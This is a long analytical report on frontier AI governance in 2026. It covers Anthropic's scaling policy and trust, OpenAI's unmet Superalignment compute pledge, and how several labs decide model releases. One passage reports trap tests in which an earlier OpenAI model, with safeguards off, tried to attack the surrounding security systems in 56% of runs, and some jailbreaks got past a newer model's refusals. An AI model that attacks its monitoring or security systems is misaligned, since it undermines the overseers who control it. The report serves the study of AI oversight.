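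Outside reviewers normally receive the report after the two executives have made their decision. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it wants to move toward finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider a report, but has not committed to it. Outside review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions meet the second condition.

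### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment applied regardless of what others did. If a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to delay training or deployment.

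Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

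The commitments that remain from Anthropic's old promise depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs.

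Neither situation resembles the race in 2026, when several companies were close together and at least some were unlikely to meet that standard. The first commitment does not apply if even one rival is close, and the second does not apply if even one is careless. The old promise was most valuable in this kind of race, because a company hardly needs a promise to be careful when caution has no drawbacks. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he takes the company's filing for its stock market listing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

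Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it said explicitly in version 3.1. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed voluntary actions the company had taken toward the principles Amodei proposes for AI legislation. But staff cannot file a noncompliance report when the company decides against a voluntary step.

The new version also improved on the old policy, which required separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic must now cover both in a Risk Report that estimates the remaining danger and explains why the benefits justify it. It must also admit when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

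The rewrite may also have made Anthropic more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, such a finding could oblige the company to stop, so its staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model fell short, and the evidence was often unclear enough to let them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the relevant research threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Such a finding now has weaker consequences for the company, which makes it easier to reach but also less protective of the public.

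### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had triggered part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article also reports criticism from the Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, who accused the company of racing toward AI that can build itself. That accusation and the timing suggest that Anthropic triggered the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

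Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, or for Anthropic to expect this, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. For this second route, the trend must also look likely to speed up further if it continues. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so a year at double speed must bring an 81-fold gain.

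*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the disclosure through successive versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. On November 2 Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not consider to have crossed the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". The November 9 and November 10 statements are compatible, since the former concerns a single model and the latter a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so readers would have had to find the news in an amended prospectus.

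METR had already examined part of the evidence. In August, Anthropic had estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

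This review shows the value and limits of Anthropic's outside checks. METR saw extensive private data and could publish its disagreement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the November finding depends on such forecasts.

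Meeting the threshold activated company plans but did not require Anthropic to pause. The plans include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and bad behavior by staff or models. Some of the planned work was already under way. Anthropic had launched its "moonshot" security research by April, and its automated jailbreak finder was complete in October. It is less clear whether the commitments about competitors now apply, because they concern models that have crossed the threshold or soon will, and Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind.

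Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan. If so, the threshold is meant to flag the same development that Anthropic tells investors it needs to keep up with its rivals. That gives a heavy responsibility to whoever can overrule the chief executive and the officer. Formally, that is mainly the board, and the trust elects most of its members.

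### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats for trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil Buddy Shah has chaired the trust, and in July 2026 it added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's appointment fits that description, since his expertise is in economics and financial crises.

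The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Its share of the board grew in stages to a majority of seats, but a vacancy could still leave it without a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of October 7, shortly before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote, so during those months he could in principle have won a vote that split the board along these lines.

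Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust more direct powers. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers needs its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. An outside review gives the trustees a source of information besides the company's briefings. The trust still cannot block an ordinary report itself. Its directors would have to persuade the board to overrule or replace the chief executive.

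The listing in November 2026 added a rival center of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
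| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |

The founders therefore control general votes, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but also protects the founders from investors who want more caution. If Kaplan is still the RSO, both people who approve a Risk Report are among the seven founders.

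Critics have long asked whether stockholders could remove the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that they could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. A paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In their post, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October.

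Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. On that reading, the trust would be a better safeguard against a future chief executive than against Amodei.

The employees would then decide a serious dispute between the trust and the founders. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that employs both effective altruists, whose charitable movement has long worried about AI, and people hoping to gain from the listing. Some employees might side with the trust on a question of safety, but a decision to hold back a model could lower the value of their shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts a discouraging precedent from 2023, when OpenAI's staff and investors forced Sam Altman's return and most of the directors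 who had fired him left.

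## Promised and delivered computing power

Formal powers like those in Anthropic's policy do little for safety researchers who can't get chips. Most technical safety work requires running or training models on hardware the company could otherwise use for its next model or for paying customers. The best-documented shortage happened at OpenAI, which launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a public pledge of compute and closed the team ten months later.

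### How OpenAI divided its chips

A developer has a limited number of chips at any moment and rents many of them from cloud companies such as Microsoft. Product groups need them to serve customers, research groups to train larger models, and safety groups to run experiments. New data centers take a long time to build, so in the short run extra chips for one group usually come from another.

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) described how OpenAI allocated computing power. Each team had a regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn doesn't name the people who set the quarterly budgets, but senior executives decided on the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when executives rejected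 a request, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

Flex compute matters because research doesn't follow a quarterly calendar. Suppose that in the second week of a quarter, a researcher finds that a test for deception works on a small model and wants to try it on a large one. If executives refuse the extra compute, the researcher may wait almost three months, and by then the company may have moved on to a new model. Because the experiment was never run, the executives haven't overruled any safety finding, and outsiders will find the refusal much harder to notice than a launch that went ahead against advice.

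The Superalignment team needed a lot of chips for the research it planned. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, proposed building an automated alignment researcher and then using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Before that, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and to search automatically for bad behavior and for suspicious activity inside a model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them, which requires a training run before the test can begin. Experiments on small models need less compute, but the team was worried about systems far more capable than any that existed, so it had good reason to work with the largest models available.

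### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. On the day of the announcement, Leike tweeted that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

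In May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever left, six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised 20%. They said the team got far less through the regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more. One of the six said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish its December 2023 experiment, in which a small model supervised a larger one. Leike had just given a similar account under his own name, saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024).

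Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs and some because OpenAI's exit agreements put the shares they had earned at risk. OpenAI did not respond to the article's claims. The sources agreed about the shortfall but disagreed about when it began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence. They said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win an argument over chips. One source said the shortage went back to the team's first days.

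The conflicting accounts suggest different causes. If the team's trouble getting compute came from the board crisis, it lost its compute because it lost the co-founder who backed it. If the trouble was there from the start, the company was not keeping its announced commitment even while that co-founder led the team.

Later reporting supports the second explanation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the profile, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware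 for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

Some of these four people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. Still, Leike is on the record in both years, and OpenAI did not offer a competing figure in either article.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, added little evidence about Superalignment's share of computing power. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that on cross-examination she called computing power necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She gave no figure for Superalignment's share, and her team had studied policy, which needs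 little computing power.

The trial was also unlikely to provide one. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that the case was not about the safety risks of AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Tech Brew reported that she quickly stopped Musk's lawyer when he tried to bring up the New Yorker profile while questioning Altman.

### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

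The table uses invented numbers to show how far apart these readings are. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used exactly that much in the first year, and tripled its use each year after that. Taken literally, the pledge is for 20 units in total. The percentages are shares of each year's use.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
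| (Company's whole use) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Nearly all in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| A fifth of each year's use | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The row with 20 units every year assumes that "compute" meant a set of chips, a fifth of which would go to alignment for as long as the pledge lasted. The bottom row shows how many people probably understood the promise. The South China Morning Post, for example, presented it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. In this example, that reading gives alignment 40 times as much computing power as the literal one, under which alignment gets half of 1% of everything the company uses over the four years.

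The literal reading also makes it harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise. The New Yorker's sources measured the team's share against the whole company's compute. In the first year of the example, 1% to 2% is one or two units, well below an even pace of five but consistent with a plan to use most of the compute near the end. If the company's use had already tripled, the same share would be three to six units, or about the even pace. It would arguably make sense to use most of the compute late, because the team planned to build its automated researcher first and scale it up afterwards.

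But nobody has reported that OpenAI told the team about such a plan, and the flex requests its executives turned down were for early experiments that later work would have depended on. Murati's reported remark doesn't fit the literal reading either. Twenty units out of 4,000 would have been an easy promise to keep, so if she called it unrealistic, she seems to have understood it as a much larger share. The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could in theory still spend the literal amount by then, and its computing power has grown so much that this would probably take only a small share of it.

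### Later promises and statements

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. OpenAI also said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. Altman repeated this on August 1 in a post reproduced by NDTV, promising "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company".

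OpenAI had a point about the team, since in 2023 it had dedicated the compute to a problem that it expected several teams to work on. But that problem was the alignment of superintelligence, and OpenAI had described this work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. By 2024 the pledge seemed to cover those efforts too, which would let OpenAI count tests of its next product, a kind of work that Altman and Greg Brockman had emphasized when they answered Leike that May. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date". This could make the promise far larger, since 20% of all compute is much more than 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023, but he gave no period and did not say how much the company had used so far.

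In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the computing power needed for its new monitoring at 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a different base. Heath (2026) pointed out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the estimate isn't 20% of all the compute OpenAI uses to run models internally, either. If a company used 1,000 units of compute, 400 of them to run models, and monitored half of those 400, the monitoring would take 40 units, or 4% of the total. Heath still called it "a substantial compute tax" and thought that investors would react strongly if a listed company did the same.

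Some readers thought the figure covered more than it did. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that OpenAI was committing 20% of its "research inference compute", but OpenAI required the monitoring only for certain work with tools on its more capable models. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon joked, "superalignment achieved". Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, also quotes Altman as telling Heath that week that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

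Altman's remark is probably true, since OpenAI was visibly building the monitoring systems. But he didn't say how much computing power was involved, and he grouped monitoring with alignment research, which serves a different purpose. Roon separated the two in another post, arguing that monitoring is useful but that only an aligned model would ultimately be safe. Altman was also speaking while OpenAI had its largest planned training run on hold, when chips are easier to spare. Alignment researchers may face more competition for them when the run goes ahead.

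Outsiders can't check any of these statements from public information. The monitoring estimate comes closest to being checkable because OpenAI can measure both the compute its monitors use and the compute used by the work they watch. An assessor with access to the company's usage records could calculate the ratio, although OpenAI says it varies a lot between workloads. They could check the 2023 pledge only if OpenAI also disclosed how much compute it had secured by that July and which projects it counted toward the pledge. Nobody could check Altman's remark as worded, because almost any increase would make it true.

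### What a verifiable pledge needs

For outsiders to check a pledge, the company would first have to define the total it is promising a share of. It might promise 5% of all the computing it does, on its own chips and on rented ones. It would have to adjust for the speed of the chips, or it could meet the target with its oldest machines. Basing the pledge on current use would also make the promised amount grow with the company, while a share of a fixed amount would matter less every year.

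The period should be short. A quarterly target would match the way OpenAI already budgets, and researchers would know within three months if the company had missed it. If the company wanted to save most of the compute for later, it could publish the schedule in advance.

Defining safety work is the hardest part. The human-feedback training behind InstructGPT made OpenAI's product both safer and more useful, so a company could count much of its ordinary training as safety work and meet its target without running any new experiments. It would help if companies reported alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring separately, and left out training they would do anyway to sell the model.

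The pledge also needs someone who can spend the allotted compute without asking the executives who run research and products. The Superalignment team relied on Sutskever's personal influence, and according to most of Kahn's sources, its position got worse when he lost that influence. Anthropic gives part of this job to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, but this is less authority than controlling the budget.

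Finally, the company would have to publish how much computing power it provided, ideally with the number of requests for more that it refused. Developers treat their total compute as a commercial secret, but they could publish a percentage without revealing the total, and an outside assessor could confirm it from the usage records. Writing the pledge into the company's safety framework would also make it enforceable in California, though the company could later lower the figure by amending the framework.

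## Who decides whether a model is released

The safety frameworks that California made binding also describe how a company decides to release a model. In most, staff test the model and write up their findings, a group of reviewers reads them, and one or more executives decide. The published rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside management can reverse the decision, and in how much outsiders can learn about who made it.

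### OpenAI's written procedure

OpenAI's rules are in the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for harm, close to the one in California's law, and also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The newer document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides on release.

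OpenAI reviews a planned release when it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. The rules cover every new frontier model the company plans to release. They can also cover a major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further on their own data. If staff can't tell whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides.

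Preparedness staff run the automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get from it after defeating the safeguards. They send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can recommend a "deep dive" with human experts.

If the model has reached the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger protections or a narrower launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes a narrower launch a more natural recommendation than a long delay.

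OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leaders also appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms, and they can decide without the group. OpenAI says the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't hold up a launch by failing to finish its review.

The SAG's findings constrain OpenAI's leaders more than its recommendations do. Once the group finds that a model has reached High, OpenAI's rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. But the same document lets leaders accept "any residual risks". If a chief executive released a model that the SAG thought poorly protected, both the executive and critics of the release could cite the document for support. OpenAI has not published an example of such a disagreement, so nobody outside the company knows which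 reading it follows.

OpenAI's board has been able to reverse the chief executive's decision since the first version of the framework. Under the 2023 plan, the advisory group was to send its safety reports to both executives and the board, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The 2025 version instead sends recommendations to the leaders, while the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. Directors are unlikely to request a report on a disagreement they don't know about.

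For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may redact any of this to protect its intellectual property or for safety. It does not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a system card may not show whether the group agreed with the release. Employees can request a summary of the recommendation.

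### Astra as a test of the procedure

GPT-6 Astra tested this procedure more than any earlier model. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that the model might have Critical hacking ability and then paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1. By then, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and judged the safeguards sufficient.

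OpenAI published some of the evidence for that judgment. On its tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also set traps to test whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. About one jailbreak in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest. The framework tells staff to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the pass marks, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was well above the mark or barely above it.

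The standard was also unsettled. The 2025 framework contains no set of safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached that level. OpenAI promised a revision in its August 18 post on pacing and declared Astra Critical two weeks later. The September announcement explains what protections such a model needs without referring to a new version of the framework. So the company seems to have judged the model against requirements it was still writing. This was probably unavoidable, since nobody had protected a model like this before, but it gave the leaders much more discretion than they would have had with a High model.

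OpenAI also limited the release, giving Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and planning to widen access later for people defending computer systems. It warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The written procedure is supposed to produce delays and limits like these. But OpenAI's announcements mention neither the SAG nor the SSC, so the public record does not show whether either body asked for them.

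### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman therefore helped oversee decisions that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned to him. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Aleksander Madry, then the head of preparedness, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

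That September OpenAI made the committee an independent body, as the committee itself had recommended, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI’s safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies machine learning, became the chair. Altman left, while D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone remained. The committee also gained the power to hold back a release over safety concerns. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called it "(almost) independent", which is fair because its members were OpenAI directors. The employees were also no longer members. They had been judging their own work, but they also knew the models better than the other members did.

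Until October 2025, the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) depended on the board that had granted them. That month OpenAI restructured, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the restructuring on conditions, several of which concerned the SSC. The committee stays with the Foundation and can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company but can observe its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

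The second condition matters most because it lets the committee object to a release that follows every written rule. If the committee could only enforce the Preparedness Framework, it would lose power whenever the company loosened the framework. But the committee is less separate from the company than the structure suggests. Taylor chairs both boards, and when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company.

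Partly for this reason, the conditions also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter was one. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and to the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer at the company. That would make him the second Foundation director who is not on the company's board.

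Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests frontier models. A footnote in the announcement says that, as an adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If this applies only to his government work, he remains free to act on the committee. The recusal keeps an OpenAI director from testing his own company's models for the government or seeing confidential results on its rivals. The government also loses his help with evaluating frontier models, which was a large part of his work there.

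Christiano gives the committee a second specialist in how these models work. OpenAI has not described the committee as having any staff, laboratory or budget of its own. In 2024 it said it would retain outside security experts to support the committee, and named former US officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Otherwise the members depend on briefings from managers, the chair's seat as an observer, and whatever reports they think to request. Members who question a test result can't easily rerun the test.

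No public evidence shows that the SSC has ever stopped or delayed a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company took certain measures, but he would not say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. Astra's delay is the most likely instance, though OpenAI presented it as the company's own decision.

The committee's power to delay releases can work even if it is never used, because managers may fix problems before a review if they expect hard questions. But a committee that approved everything would leave the same public record. Without revealing anything about its products, OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed and how many it delayed or attached conditions to.

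### Google DeepMind's approval step

Google DeepMind's release rules are in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, which the company still listed as the newest version that July. A new frontier model must have a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google DeepMind also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Staff check for this by comparing versions after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The second condition is the weaker one because the company judges whether its own argument still holds.

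The assessment relies on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a danger threshold. Staff set an alert below that level so that it should trigger before the model gets there. Since April, Google has also used lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some risks of significant but less than severe harm. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, and an "appropriate governance function" must then accept the remaining risk before release.

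On paper, this gives the reviewers more power than OpenAI's SAG has, because Google may not release the model until they agree. Google does not say who the reviewers are, but they are most likely the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) names as the body that approves DeepMind's models. Google has not explained what happens if the forum approves a release that DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council opposes. The forum's approval is a formality in hard cases if its members are also responsible for launch dates; otherwise, it could be one of the stronger checks in the industry. The newsletter frontierrisk criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

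Nobody outside Google's management has a written right to reverse the release decision. The AGI Futures Council includes some Alphabet directors, but it can only make recommendations. Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a Critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This doesn't apply if Google thinks it has dealt with the risk, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

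### Meta and Microsoft

METR counts Meta and Microsoft among the nine developers whose frameworks set capability thresholds. Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backward to the steps an attacker would need to take. Meta must stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these attacks and Meta can't reduce the risk. The framework calls this the Critical level. A model at the High level would significantly help an attacker but not enable the attack. Only a core research team may use such a model, and Meta may not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate.

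Under Meta's framework, research and product teams review the assessment, with other specialists as needed, and senior decision-makers can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework gives the board no role in this. Since Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, any appeal inside the company effectively ends with him. These rules predate the Muse models that Meta released in 2026.

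Microsoft has had to review both its own models and OpenAI's. For OpenAI's models, the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021, before ChatGPT. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release, or before a company built it into a product. The review included a search for capabilities the developers had not known about, and staff documented the risks they had found, measured and reduced. Several models had gone through the process, including GPT-4.

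The joint board allowed Microsoft, which had its own engineers and lawyers, to review OpenAI's findings. No other company's procedure included such a second review at the time. Microsoft had good reason to be careful because its own name would be on many of the products. But it had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted to sell the same models, so both companies had an interest in launching them. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks mentions the joint board. If it still meets, it does so outside OpenAI's published procedure.

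Executive officers decide whether to release Microsoft's own most capable models, and they receive an account of each model's abilities before and after safeguards are applied. Microsoft's framework, like Google's and Meta's, describes no body outside management that can reverse their decisions.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

Each of these frameworks lets a company consider what its competitors have released, on the reasoning that holding back a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The clauses vary widely in how much a company must do before using them.

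OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases is the strictest. The company may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI did not rely on this clause in its case for releasing Astra.

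Google considers rivals' models, among other factors, when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Its example is a public model with similar abilities and weaker protections, which would mean that Google's own release adds little danger. For the security of model weights, matching what others do can be enough. Google doesn't have to announce that it has relied on a competitor. For thresholds on automated AI research, it doesn't list rivals' models as a consideration and looks instead at how its own model tends to behave.

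Meta and Microsoft measure a model's risk by comparing it with what is already available. A new Meta model could hardly "uniquely" enable an attack that a freely available model already made possible. Microsoft measures how much its model adds to tools people can already get, including models whose weights anyone can download. Under both approaches, a model can fall below a threshold because the world has become more dangerous, without any decision that people would recognize as relaxing a rule. Anthropic also uses such comparisons, but its board and its trust must approve when the argument relies heavily on them.

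These clauses all let the least careful developer with a comparable model set the standard for the others. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's slows the decline, but OpenAI could still end up only slightly better than a company with almost no safeguards. The public announcement may be more useful, because other developers, customers and regulators would learn that the standard was falling while they could still respond.

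### Two more weeks

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on a Thursday. Tests show it can carry out end-to-end cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, which would count as High under OpenAI's framework. Engineers have added classifiers to block such requests, but testers got past them twice in three days and ask for two more weeks to find out how common such gaps are. The table uses the February 2025 rules for Meta and Microsoft.

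| Company | Who can grant the two weeks | Who can refuse | Who can override a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice | The same person, even against that advice | The SSC or the board |
| Google DeepMind | The unnamed governance function, probably the Launch Review forum | The same body | Nobody named; in practice senior management |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | The same people | Nobody named; in practice the chief executive |
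| Microsoft | The executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | The same people | Nobody named; in practice the chief executive |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with no rule for a split | The board |

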